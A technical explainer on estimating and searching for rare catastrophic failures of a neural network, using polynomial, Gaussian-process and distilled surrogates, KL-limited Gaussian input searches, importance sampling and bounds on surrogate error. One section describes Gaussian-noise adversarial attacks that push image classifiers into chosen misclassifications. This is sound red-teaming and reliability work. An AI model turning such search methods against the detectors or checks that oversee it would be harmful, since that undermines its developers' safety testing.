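The network isn't quadratic, so a quadratic surrogate should be the quadratic closest to it. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, truncating the Hermite series gives the best low-degree fit in mean squared error, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* notes. The best straight line is 0.399 + 0.5x, which explains 73% of the variance of the ReLU's output. The best quadratic is 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x², which explains 97%.

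*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) extended this to whole networks with one hidden layer. The linear fit is ordinary least squares, which requires the covariance between the network's output and each input. Belrose and Rigg compute this with Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussians. By the lemma, the covariance between an input and a unit's output is the input's covariance with the unit's value before the activation function, multiplied by the function's average slope. For higher-degree polynomials, they reduce each integral over many variables to a combination of single-variable integrals.

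One test used a ReLU network trained to classify handwritten digits. The test inputs came from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit class, with that class's mean and covariance. The quadratic surrogate explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs even at the end of training. The linear fit worsened sharply between about 500 and 4,000 training steps. The quadratic fit stayed roughly constant between 500 and 1,000 steps, when the linear fit began to fail. A linear surrogate that works early in training may therefore fail later.

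Belrose and Rigg also checked whether the linear approximation identified what the network relied on. They used its coefficients to find the ten most important directions in the 784-dimensional input space, then removed them from every test image. Removing four brought the original network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy of the network and its approximations fell by almost exactly the same amount as directions were removed. This is good evidence that a polynomial can predict a network's behaviour on unusual inputs, but predicting average accuracy over a whole test set is very different from predicting a failure on one input in a million.

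The amount of computation required limits the polynomial's degree. With 784 inputs, a quadratic has about 308,000 squares and pairwise products for each output, and a cubic adds about 80 million more terms. Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the highest feasible for large networks. They could not compute even the exact quadratic for their mixture of Gaussians, because the least-squares problem involved a matrix with about 95 billion entries. They started from the solution for standard Gaussian inputs, where this matrix is diagonal, and improved it by training on samples from the mixture. A single Gaussian reference distribution avoids the problem, since a change of variables turns it into the standard case.

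The *nn2poly* software (Morala and Ucar, 2025) replaces each activation function with a Taylor expansion, which matches the function's value and derivatives at one point. This method handles several layers, but it suits smooth activation functions better than the ReLU, whose Taylor expansion away from zero is only a straight line.

Developers can also make the target model polynomial from the start. A bilinear layer multiplies two affine functions of its input, entry by entry, so each output is exactly quadratic in the input. Belrose and Rigg report that such layers perform about as well as the gated layers common in language models. But the degree doubles with each layer, so three stacked layers give a polynomial of degree eight, whose average depends on much more than the input's mean and covariance.

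A quadratic can't level off, which is its main weakness as a surrogate. The one that explained 97% of the ReLU's variance predicts 4.4 at x = −6, where the true value is 0, and 10.4 at x = 6, where the true value is 6. These overestimates barely affect the fit because inputs that extreme are rare, but they grow as a search moves outwards, and a search for high scores tends to move towards them. Higher degrees don't necessarily help. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, approximated a step function with polynomials of increasing degree. The mean squared error fell towards zero, but the polynomials kept oscillating around the failure threshold, and the predicted failure rate was about three quarters at any degree, when the true rate was a half.

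### Surrogates with error bars

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a limited number of evaluations and gives a standard deviation with every estimate. Engineers often call the method kriging. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the scores at two inputs should agree and usually shrinks as the inputs move apart. After n evaluations at x₁, …, x_n with scores y, the estimate and its variance at a new input x are

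m(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

K is the table of kernel values between evaluated inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each evaluated input. The variance v(x) is small near an evaluated input. Far from all of them, m(x) returns to a default value and v(x) rises to its maximum.

Given the evaluations so far, the chance that x is catastrophic is Φ((m(x) − t)/√v(x)). The formula resembles the one for a Gaussian danger score, but the spread now comes from uncertainty about the function at a fixed input rather than from random inputs. If the estimate m(x) is 1 and the threshold t is 3, the chance is about 0.003% when the standard deviation √v(x) is 0.5 and 16% when it is 2. A search that uses this probability can try inputs where the surrogate is uncertain as well as inputs where it predicts a failure.

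With a bell-shaped kernel of width ℓ, the average of m(x) over N(μ, Σ) is exact. The estimate m(x) is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the evaluated inputs, and the average of each bump is

E[k(x, x_i)] = det(I + Σ/ℓ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−½(μ − x_i)ᵀ(Σ + ℓ²I)⁻¹(μ − x_i))

The catastrophe rate has no such formula in general, so users sample the surrogate, which costs far less than running the real system.

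*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that a Gaussian process surrogate can work with few evaluations. The method draws most new inputs from regions where the surrogate predicts that failure is likely. It draws a slowly shrinking share from the reference distribution, so that it doesn't permanently ignore regions predicted to be safe. In one test with two-dimensional inputs and four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 evaluations. For a failure rate of about 9 in 100,000, the estimate settled after roughly 200 evaluations. Plain sampling would need about a million to reach a relative error of 10%.

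Part of that accuracy comes from a correction. Using the surrogate's estimate in place of the true simulator carries over the surrogate's bias, and *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) points out that even small errors misclassify inputs close to the failure boundary. Renganathan and Booth therefore split the true rate into two parts:

E[f] = E[g] + E[f − g]

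They estimate the first part from very many surrogate runs, which take little compute, and the average surrogate error from the few hundred real evaluations, reweighted to account for where the method drew them. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret, 2011) had already used a correction for the same purpose, but multiplied the surrogate estimate by it instead of adding it. Both corrections are unbiased, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If no real evaluation lands in a failure region that the surrogate has missed, the measured correction for that region is zero.

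The tests in Renganathan and Booth's paper used between two and five input dimensions, and neural networks usually have far more. In 784 dimensions, two independent draws from a standard Gaussian are nearly always about 40 units apart, so a kernel based on distance assigns almost the same similarity to every pair. The computation required by an exact Gaussian process also grows as the cube of the number of evaluations. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to find failures of image classifiers. Its method makes the search manageable by changing only the parts of an image that most influence the classifier's decision, describing those changes on a coarse grid, and using an approximate Gaussian process that needs less computation. The search can't find a failure that requires a pattern finer than the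 grid or a change outside the selected parts of the image.

### A smaller copy of the network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers usually run both on inputs sampled from P and adjust the student's weights to reduce the average squared difference between their outputs. Cumulant propagation can replace the samples, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* demonstrates this only for a random, untrained teacher.

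A student network can represent much more than a quadratic can, including outputs that level off, thresholds, and interactions among many inputs. But a student with more than one hidden layer needs moment or cumulant propagation, which adds its own error to the imitation error.

Narrowing the student network reduces the compute needed to analyse it but increases the error, because cumulant propagation is more accurate on wide networks. If the compressed method's rates for K = 3 carry over from random networks to trained students, analysing a student one eighth as wide takes about 1/512 of the compute, but the squared error is about 512 times larger. Removing layers reduces both the compute and the error, so a shallow, wide student is probably a better surrogate than a deep, narrow one.

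The more serious loss comes from the training data. If the catastrophic behaviour never appears in the sample, training never penalises the student for failing to reproduce it, and favours using a small student's limited capacity on common inputs. The student may still match the teacher in the rare cases, but nothing in its training ensures this.

### Why a good average fit hides the tail

The same problem affects any surrogate fitted to minimize average error. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁶ on P. A surrogate that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ on f. It explains none of the variance in f, but developers can't see that from a sample with no catastrophes.

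When the surrogate predicts a continuous danger score, a good overall fit can also hide missed catastrophes. Suppose the score has variance 1 on P, and the surrogate is correct everywhere except on the catastrophic inputs, which have probability 10⁻⁶ and for which its prediction is ten standard deviations too low. These misses add 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 to the mean squared error, so the surrogate still explains 99.99% of the variance. A surrogate that explains 95% of the variance has an error of 0.05, which is 500 times the error from missing the catastrophes.

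The search then changes how much each error counts. In the earlier example with the threshold at 6, moving the input distribution three units towards the failures makes errors in the failing region count more than a million times as much, although the surrogate's fit on P hasn't changed.

Engineers have long known that a surrogate can fit well and still give the wrong failure rate. The review *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) concludes that quadratic surfaces, polynomial expansions and kriging all lack a guarantee that the surrogate's failure probability is close to the true one. Li and Xiu give an example in which the surrogate converges uniformly to the true score but always predicts a failure rate of 1 when the true rate is 0. The example is contrived because the true score equals the failure threshold at every input. If the score were spread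 smoothly, a surrogate that kept improving would eventually give the right rate, but it might have to be extremely accurate to estimate a rate of 10⁻⁶.

Li and Xiu's remedy is to trust the surrogate when its predicted score is far from the threshold and run the real system when it is close. They prove that the error in the estimated rate is below ε if the band around the threshold extends farther on each side than the surrogate's root mean square error divided by √ε. If a surrogate explains 99% of the variance of a score with standard deviation 1, its root mean square error is 0.1. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% requires an ε of 10⁻⁷, so the band must extend 316 standard deviations on each side. Practically every input falls inside that band and has to be run on the real system. On a distribution where the failure rate is 10%, the same relative accuracy requires a band of only one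 standard deviation on each side, provided the surrogate is equally accurate there.

That condition is a strong reason to refit the surrogate as the search moves away from P. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a fixed input distribution. It fits one polynomial to the whole input space to capture the overall trend, then adds local polynomials near the predicted failure boundary, where the global one is weakest. This improves the fit around failures that the global surrogate detects at least weakly, but if the global surrogate misses a failure region entirely, the method has no boundary there to refine.

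The choice between surrogates depends mainly on the number of input dimensions and the depth of the target model.

| Surrogate | How developers build it | What is exact over N(μ, Σ) | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage linearisation | Take slopes before and after one ReLU layer at a chosen input | Mean and variance | Memory for the slopes, and new slopes whenever μ moves | Bends in all other layers, including units that are off at the chosen input |
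| Quadratic | Least-squares fit over a Gaussian, or a bilinear layer in the target model | Mean for any distribution; catastrophe rate by a one-variable integral | Coefficients grow as the square of the input dimension | Thresholds, levelling off and interactions among three or more inputs |
| Gaussian process | Evaluate the target model at selected inputs | Average predicted score, with a bell-shaped kernel | Cube of the number of evaluations | Sharp or isolated failures far from evaluated inputs, especially in high dimensions |
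| Distilled network | Train a smaller network to copy the target model's outputs | Mean and covariance with one hidden layer; otherwise nothing in general | Training, then moment or cumulant propagation | Rare behaviour missing from the training sample |

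## How are the mean and covariance optimised?

Once developers have a surrogate g, the search looks for the Gaussian on which the average of g is highest, within a fixed distance of the reference distribution P:

maximise E over x ∼ N(μ, Σ) of [g(x)]

subject to KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ P) ≤ ε

If g predicts the outcome f, its average is the predicted catastrophe rate. Developers can use the danger score instead, since its average is often easier to compute, but the search may then return a different distribution. They also set ε, the largest KL divergence, in nats, that they will accept.

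### What the limit prevents

Suppose the input is a single number and the surrogate predicts a catastrophe whenever it exceeds 5. Without a limit, the search can keep raising the mean, and the inputs become less and less like those the target model will receive. If the surrogate predicts catastrophes only between 5 and 5.1, the search instead shrinks the variance until the distribution is concentrated on a single bad input.

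The KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. If P is N(μ₀, Σ₀) and inputs have n dimensions, then

KL = ½ [tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ) + (μ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(μ − μ₀) − n + ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ)]

A change of variables turns any such P into the standard Gaussian N(0, I), provided that it has some spread in every direction. The formula then simplifies to

KL = ½ [tr(Σ) + |μ|² − n − ln det Σ]

The term |μ|² limits how far the mean can move, and tr(Σ) limits how far the distribution can spread. The term −ln det Σ grows without bound as any variance approaches zero, so the distribution can't collapse to a point. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth in one direction adds about 1.8 nats to the penalty, and doing so in all 784 directions of a small image adds about 1,400.

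The reference distribution P has to be smooth, such as a Gaussian. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) explains that if P is a finite set of recorded inputs, the worst case under a KL penalty only reweights those inputs. So it can't include a failure that is missing from the data. Developers with a data set would therefore fit a Gaussian to it first.

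A KL limit doesn't keep every input within its physical range. If a pixel must lie between 0 and 1, a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 produces impossible values about 5% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to 32%. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) describes bell-shaped distributions that could fix this. They are exactly zero outside a bounded region and have gradient formulas much like the Gaussian ones. But the region is an ellipsoid, so it would only roughly match a separate range for each pixel.

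### Shifting the cloud or widening it

Suppose P = N(0, 1) and a catastrophe occurs whenever the input exceeds 5. The catastrophe rate on P is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Shifting the mean by 2 raises the rate to 1.35 × 10⁻³, with a divergence from P of 2 nats. Doubling the standard deviation instead raises it to 6.2 × 10⁻³, with a divergence of 0.81 nats. In this example, widening the distribution gives more than four times the rate that shifting it does, with less than half the divergence.

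Widening has the advantage because the threshold is far from the mean. For small changes, widening raises the rate more per nat than shifting does whenever the threshold is more than √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations above the mean. But widening alone cannot raise the rate above 50%, since half the distribution stays below the mean. The best Gaussian within 2 nats combines the two, with a mean of about 1.14, a standard deviation of about 2.32 and a catastrophe rate of 4.8%.

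In high dimensions, widening the distribution keeps the KL divergence small only if the search finds the right direction. Doubling the standard deviation in one direction adds 0.81 nats, but doubling it in all 784 adds about 630. Shifting the mean by a distance of 2 adds 2 nats regardless of the number of dimensions.

Restricting the search to Gaussians lowers the highest rate it can find. Among all distributions within 2 nats of P, the worst makes the failing inputs more common, leaves everything else in proportion, and has a catastrophe rate of about 16%. The gap between Gaussians and all distributions is wider for rarer failures. If the failures lie beyond a single threshold and their rate on P is one in a trillion, some distribution only 0.22 nats away has a rate of 1%, but the nearest Gaussian with that rate is about 2.4 nats away. A Gaussian search could therefore miss failures when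 ε is very small.

On the other hand, the restriction rules out some artificial distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a formula, due to Marshall and Olkin, for the highest possible failure rate among all distributions with mean 0 and covariance I. If the failure region is convex and its nearest point is at distance Δ from the origin, this rate is 1/(1 + Δ²). For Δ = 5 it is 3.8%, about 130,000 times the Gaussian rate. The worst distribution puts that 3.8% of its probability on a single point at the edge of the failure region.

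### Which way to move

The search needs to know how the average of g changes with μ and Σ. For a smooth g there are two formulas, known as Bonnet's theorem and Price's theorem:

gradient for μ = E[∇g(x)]

gradient for Σ = ½ E[∇²g(x)]

Here ∇g is the list of slopes of g, and ∇²g, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives, which measure curvature. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) derives both theorems. Bonnet's theorem holds because moving the mean moves every input in the cloud by the same amount, so the average of g changes at a rate equal to its average slope. Widening the cloud slightly is like adding a little independent noise to every input. The noise pushes each input up as often as down, so the effects of the slopes cancel on average, and the average of g changes by half the average curvature times the variance of the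 noise.

*Fast Second-Order Stochastic Backpropagation for Variational Inference* (2015) shows that the average curvature of g also equals the curvature of the average of g as μ moves. Widening the cloud therefore raises the predicted rate wherever that rate rises more and more steeply as the cloud moves. In the example with the threshold at 5, this is true until the mean reaches 5, after which narrowing the cloud raises the rate.

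Price's theorem is awkward to use on samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation. With a ReLU surrogate, the theorem can also give the wrong answer. The function consists of straight pieces, so its Hessian is zero at almost every input, and averaging the Hessian over samples would give a covariance gradient of zero. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the true gradient with respect to the variance is 0.199, and all of it comes from the bend at zero. *A general version of Price's theorem* (2017) extends the formula to functions with bends and jumps. The formulas for the average of a ReLU or a step function already account for the bend or jump, so differentiating them gives the right gradient.

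If g is a program that can't be differentiated, we can still optimise the mean and covariance using only its values. *Black-box Optimizer with Implicit Natural Gradient* (2019) gives the gradient for μ as E[Σ⁻¹(x − μ)g(x)], which moves the mean towards inputs where g is high. But if g is 0 on every sample, the estimated gradient is 0 too.

Even a correct gradient may be too small for an optimiser to act on. At the start of the example, the rate rises by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per unit of μ, which standard software might treat as flat. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, had this problem when searching for product designs with failure rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, and solved it by working with the logarithm of the failure rate. At the start of the example, the logarithm has a slope of 5.2. With a fixed KL limit, taking the logarithm doesn't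 change which distribution is best, because the logarithm rises whenever the rate does.

### Keeping the covariance valid

A covariance matrix must be symmetric and can't give any direction a negative variance, but an ordinary gradient step can make a variance negative. For example, if a variance is 0.1, its gradient is −0.5 and the step size is 0.5, the next value is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.15.

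The usual remedy is to write Σ = LLᵀ, where the matrix L has zeros above its diagonal, and to optimise L instead of Σ. Any such L gives a valid covariance. If L's diagonal entries are positive, the KL formula also becomes easier to compute, because ln det Σ is twice the sum of their logarithms.

The factor L also makes it possible to avoid the Hessian. An input from the Gaussian can be written x = μ + Lz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient with respect to L is then the average of ∇g(x)zᵀ, which requires only first derivatives of g. This works for ReLU surrogates but not for a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

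With P = N(0, I), the whole search looks like this:

```
μ = 0,  L = identity matrix,  τ = 1
repeat until μ, L and τ settle:
    Σ = L Lᵀ
    J = ln(average of g over N(μ, Σ))
    K = ½(sum of squared entries of L + |μ|² − n) − sum of ln(L_ii)
    move μ and L a small step uphill on J − τK
    τ = max(0, τ + s(K − ε))
return D* = N(μ, Σ)
```

K is the KL divergence, τ is the penalty per nat of divergence, and s is a small step size. When the divergence exceeds the limit, τ increases, which pulls the distribution back towards P, and when the divergence is below the limit, τ decreases.

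For an input with 784 dimensions, L has 307,720 adjustable entries. Keeping only its diagonal reduces that to 784, but the distribution can then stretch only along the original axes, so it can't tilt towards a failure that requires several inputs to rise together. A search that follows the slope can also settle on a distribution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so it makes sense to run it from several starting points.

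### When the best distribution has a formula

If the surrogate is a quadratic danger score, no iteration is necessary. Replace the limit with a penalty and maximise

E over x ∼ D of [g(x)] − τ·KL(D ‖ P)

Among all distributions, Gaussian or not, the best D is proportional to P(x)·exp(g(x)/τ), provided that this has a finite total. Each increase of τ in an input's score makes the input e times more likely relative to P. For g(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c and P = N(0, I), the exponents add up to

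−½xᵀ(I − 2A/τ)x + bᵀx/τ + constant

This is the exponent of a Gaussian with

Σ⁻¹ = I − 2A/τ

μ = Σb/τ

The result holds only if τ is more than twice the largest eigenvalue of A, which measures the score's greatest upward curvature in any direction. Otherwise exp(g(x)/τ) grows at least as fast as the bell curve falls, and no best distribution exists.

In one dimension, take A = 0.25, b = 0.5, c = 0 and τ = 1. Then Σ⁻¹ = 0.5, so the variance is 2 and the mean is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The average score, AΣ + Aμ² + bμ, rises from 0.25 on P to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the divergence is 0.65 nats. The gradients confirm that this is the best point, because the average score and the penalty rise at the same rate there. Per unit of the mean, the score rises by 2Aμ + b = 1 and so does the penalty. Per unit of the variance, both rise by 0.25.

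The solution is sensitive to τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.6 gives a mean of 5, a variance of 6 and a divergence of about 14 nats, and at τ = 0.5 there is no solution.

A fixed KL limit avoids this problem. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (2026), a paper about controlling systems disturbed by random noise, proves that for a score of the form xᵀMx, where M is nonzero and has no negative eigenvalues, every positive limit ε corresponds to exactly one valid penalty, which is found by minimising a function of one variable. The paper also proves that the worst distribution within the limit is Gaussian, so restricting the search to Gaussians does not exclude the worst case for these scores. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) helps explain why. Among distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has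 the smallest KL divergence from a Gaussian reference, and the average of a quadratic score depends only on the mean and covariance.

These formulas maximise the average danger score, not the catastrophe rate. If the score is linear, A is zero and the formula gives Σ = I, so the search only shifts the mean. In the example with the threshold at 5, this gives a catastrophe rate of 0.135% at 2 nats. Maximising the rate directly gives 4.8%, about 35 times as much, because the search can also widen the distribution. The average score is a reasonable starting point, but the search should switch to the rate whenever the surrogate can provide it.

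### Limiting distance in another way

Distributionally robust optimisation also uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the root mean square distance moved under the most economical plan. From N(0, 1) to N(μ, σ²) it equals

√(μ² + (σ − 1)²)

Shifting the mean by 2 therefore counts as a change of 2, and doubling the standard deviation counts as a change of 1. For the quadratic score xᵀMx, *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* shows that the worst case under this limit is again Gaussian. Moving each input x to θ(θI − M)⁻¹x, where θ depends on the limit, produces this worst case. It stretches the distribution most in the directions where the score rises fastest.

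The choice between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance affects which failures the search can find. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the fitted Gaussian has no spread in that direction, and the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution in which the pixel varies. Brightening the pixel adds only a moderate Wasserstein distance, so a search with a Wasserstein limit could find a failure that depends on it. But a Wasserstein limit doesn't prevent the distribution from collapsing to a single point. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions is at a distance of only √784 = 28 from a point at its centre. A search that uses this limit probably also needs a minimum variance in each direction.

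### Gaussian attacks on image classifiers

Alfadly and colleagues used their two-stage linearisation to run a simple version of this search. They added Gaussian noise to an image and adjusted the noise until the network's average score was highest for a wrong class. To limit the number of variables, they gave every pixel independent noise with the same variance.

In the first experiment they chose a digit j for LeNet to report and minimised

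(highest average score among the other digits) − (average score for j)

The researchers allowed the mean of each pixel's noise to move by up to 30 on a scale with a range of 255, and capped the variance at 2. In one example, they altered a handwritten 9 so that LeNet read it as a 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8. They checked each attack by sampling ten noisy images and running the real network on them. At least 90% of the changed predictions were the intended digit. It was hard to make the network predict some digits without larger changes.

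They also tried changing only a few randomly chosen pixels, 4% for LeNet and 2% for AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs. To make this work on the digits, they let the mean noise reach 550 in either direction, more than twice the range of pixel values. Noise that large makes the inputs unrealistic, which a limit should prevent.

Their third version exchanged the goal and the constraint. It required the wrong class to win by a chosen margin and looked for the mildest noise that achieved this:

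minimise (sum of |μ| over all pixels) + (total variation of μ)

The sum of absolute values favours leaving most pixels unchanged. The total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches over scattered dots. In this version, the variance stayed fixed at 1 and the search adjusted only the mean. The changes it found were often easy to interpret. For example, to turn a 3 into a 9, it altered the upper left of the digit, where a 9 has a stroke that a 3 lacks.

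The largest test used photographs of faces showing seven emotions and a variant of AlexNet that classified 64% of them correctly. The researchers took ten photographs of each emotion and tried to make the network classify them as each of the other six. Success rates for the 42 pairs ranged from 60% to 100%, with an average of about 91%. The hardest change was from surprise to sadness. In a follow-up test on 30 photographs of surprise, the researchers required a larger margin. The attack succeeded more often, and the mean still barely changed for about 90% of the pixels.

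These experiments show that gradients from a surrogate can lead to a Gaussian on which the real network fails. They provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes. In the first experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 on a scale of 255, so each distribution was little more than one altered image with faint noise. The covariance was either fixed or reduced to a single number, so the experiments hardly tested the search over Σ. Misclassifying a deliberately altered image is also a common failure that ordinary attacks can find, and the researchers didn't claim that their method worked better.

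### Searching with samples

The cross-entropy method finds a mean and covariance without any gradient. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* describes it as a search for the best importance-sampling distribution within a chosen family, such as the Gaussians. A basic version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the current Gaussian and compute their danger scores.
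2. Keep the 100 inputs with the highest scores.
3. Set μ and Σ to the mean and covariance of those 100 inputs.
4. Repeat until the lowest score among the inputs kept passes the catastrophe threshold.

The method needs only a danger score, so it can run on a surrogate or, with enough compute, on the target model itself. But the cloud may shrink before it reaches the failures. In the example with the threshold at 5, the first round moves the mean to about 1.75 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.41. The second round moves the mean to about 2.48 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.17. Each step is smaller than the last, and the mean never gets beyond about 2.98.

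To estimate a failure rate, users weight each kept input x by P(x)/D(x), where D is the current Gaussian, as in ordinary importance sampling. With enough samples, D then approaches the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the failing inputs under P. In the example, that Gaussian has mean 5.19 and standard deviation 0.18.

Adaptive importance sampling updates its sampling distribution, called the proposal, after each batch of results. The ideal proposal is P restricted to the failing inputs. Renganathan and Booth note that a single draw from it gives the exact failure rate, because every failing input has an importance weight equal to that rate. Writing down this proposal requires knowing the failure rate already, so adaptive methods approximate it. Buckingham and colleagues mention a much simpler proposal that keeps the mean of P and multiplies its standard deviations by a constant.

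A poor proposal can be worse than plain sampling, and a high failure rate doesn't make a proposal good. The table compares several proposals for the example with a threshold of 5. The last column gives the number of samples needed to estimate the failure rate on P with a relative error of 10%.

| Distribution | KL from P (nats) | Catastrophe rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 0 | 0.000029% | 350 million |
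| Mean shifted by 2 | 2 | 0.135% | 85,000 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.81 | 0.62% | 34,000 |
| Best Gaussian within 2 nats | 2 | 4.8% | 6,500 |
| Mean shifted to the threshold | 12.5 | 50% | 570 |
| Gaussian fitted to the failing inputs | 14.7 | 85% | No reliable number |

The Gaussian fitted to the failing inputs has the highest catastrophe rate but is the worst proposal distribution. Its tails are so thin that it almost never produces an input well above the threshold, and when it does, the weight P(x)/D(x) is very large, so the variance of the estimate is infinite.

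*Rare-Event Simulation* uses the much better choice in the row above. It finds the most probable input in the failure region, called a dominating point, then moves the mean there and leaves the covariance unchanged. If one point doesn't cover the region, the method rules out the half-space that the point covers, finds the next point, and uses a mixture of Gaussians centred on all of them. For a ReLU network, it finds each point with mixed-integer programming, an exact search over which units are on or off. This is possible when the surrogate is small. The method also depends on the search finding a concrete bad input.

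Developers can estimate the catastrophe rate with a proposal 12.5 nats from P because the importance weights correct for the difference. Training on unweighted samples from that proposal has no such correction, so the target model would learn from inputs centred five standard deviations from the mean of P and might lose accuracy on ordinary ones. Developers can use one surrogate for both estimation and training, with a KL-limited search to choose the training distribution and a separate proposal to measure the catastrophe rate on P before and after training.

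## Do worst cases found on a surrogate hold for the original model?

A search on a surrogate ends with a distribution D* and a predicted catastrophe rate. What matters is the true rate, which developers would measure by running the target model and its detector on inputs from D*. The two are related by the same split that Renganathan and Booth used to correct a biased surrogate:

E over x ∼ D* of [f(x)] = E over x ∼ D* of [g(x)] + E over x ∼ D* of [f(x) − g(x)]

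The last term is the average surrogate error on D*. If the predicted rate is 5% and the average error is −4 percentage points, the true rate is 1%.

### Why the winning prediction is usually too high

Moving the error to the other side gives

predicted rate on D = true rate on D + average of (g − f) on D

The search maximises the left-hand side, which it can do either by finding more failures or by finding inputs on which the surrogate overestimates the failure rate. It can't distinguish between the two because it never runs the target model. Kuang and Lin's two-unit network never fails, so the entire predicted failure rate of 4.2% is overestimation.

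This happens even if the surrogate's errors average zero over all the candidate distributions. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true rate of 2%, and the predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such predictions is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the search returns a predicted rate of about 3.6%. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

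In practice the true rates differ too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_t and s_e, the expected real share of the lead is s_t²/(s_t² + s_e²). This share is a half when s_e equals s_t, and a fifth when s_e is twice s_t.

Underestimates of the danger are harder to notice than overestimates. The search avoids input distributions whose danger the surrogate underestimates, so nobody runs the target model on them.

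If the surrogate's average error is at most δ on every allowed distribution, the true rate on D* is within 2δ of the true worst case. The surrogate's prediction for the truly worst distribution is at most δ too low, and its prediction for D* is at least as high. The true rate on D* is at most δ below that prediction. For example, if δ is 1 percentage point and the true worst case is 5%, the true rate on D* is at least 3%.

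D* can be useful even when its predicted rate is badly wrong, because finding a bad distribution only requires the surrogate to rank distributions correctly. For example, if the surrogate always predicts half the original model's rate, the search still returns the same D*, since halving every prediction doesn't change which is highest.

### A bound on the gap

Developers fit the surrogate on P, so they know something about its error there. To relate this to its error on D*, let w(x) = D*(x)/P(x), the factor by which D* makes each input more or less common. Averaging over D* is the same as averaging over P with weights w:

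E over D* of [f − g] = E over P of [w·(f − g)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

|E over D* of [f − g]| ≤ √(E over P of [(f − g)²]) × √(E over P of [w²])

The first factor is the surrogate's root-mean-square error on P. For the second, note that w averages 1 over P, so the average of w² is 1 plus the variance of w. That variance is the χ² divergence of D* from P, which gives

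gap ≤ (root-mean-square error on P) × √(1 + χ²(D*‖P))

If D* is P with its mean shifted by d standard deviations, the second factor is exp(d²/2). For a shift of 2, the factor is 7.4, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on P allows a gap of 0.37. If the predicted rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 87%. For a shift of 3, the factor is 90 and the allowed gap is 4.5, so the bound is useless, because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

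Widening is worse. If a one-dimensional D* keeps the mean of P but has v times its variance, then

1 + χ² = 1/√(v(2 − v))

This becomes infinite when v reaches 2, because w² then grows in the tails at least as fast as the bell curve of P falls. The KL divergence there is only 0.15 nats, so a KL limit doesn't keep the bound finite. In the earlier example with a threshold at 5, the best Gaussian within 2 nats had a variance of about 5.4, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

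The error can be finite even when the bound is infinite. If both f and g are always 0 or 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 means the surrogate is wrong on 1 input in 400 from P. In the worst case, these errors all fall on the inputs whose probability D* increases most relative to P. The last column of the table gives the share of D* that the errors would then cover.

| D*, compared with a standard Gaussian P | KL (nats) | Factor | Gap the bound allows | Largest share of D* on which a 0-or-1 surrogate is wrong |
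|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 3.5% |
| Mean shifted by 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 21% |
| Mean shifted by 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 4.5 | 58% |
| Variance 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Variance 2 | 0.15 | Infinite | No limit | 3.3% |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.81 | Infinite | No limit | 13% |
| Variance 1.1 in all 784 directions | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.36 | 19% |

This fix does not work for a surrogate that predicts a danger score, such as a quadratic, because its error can be arbitrarily large.

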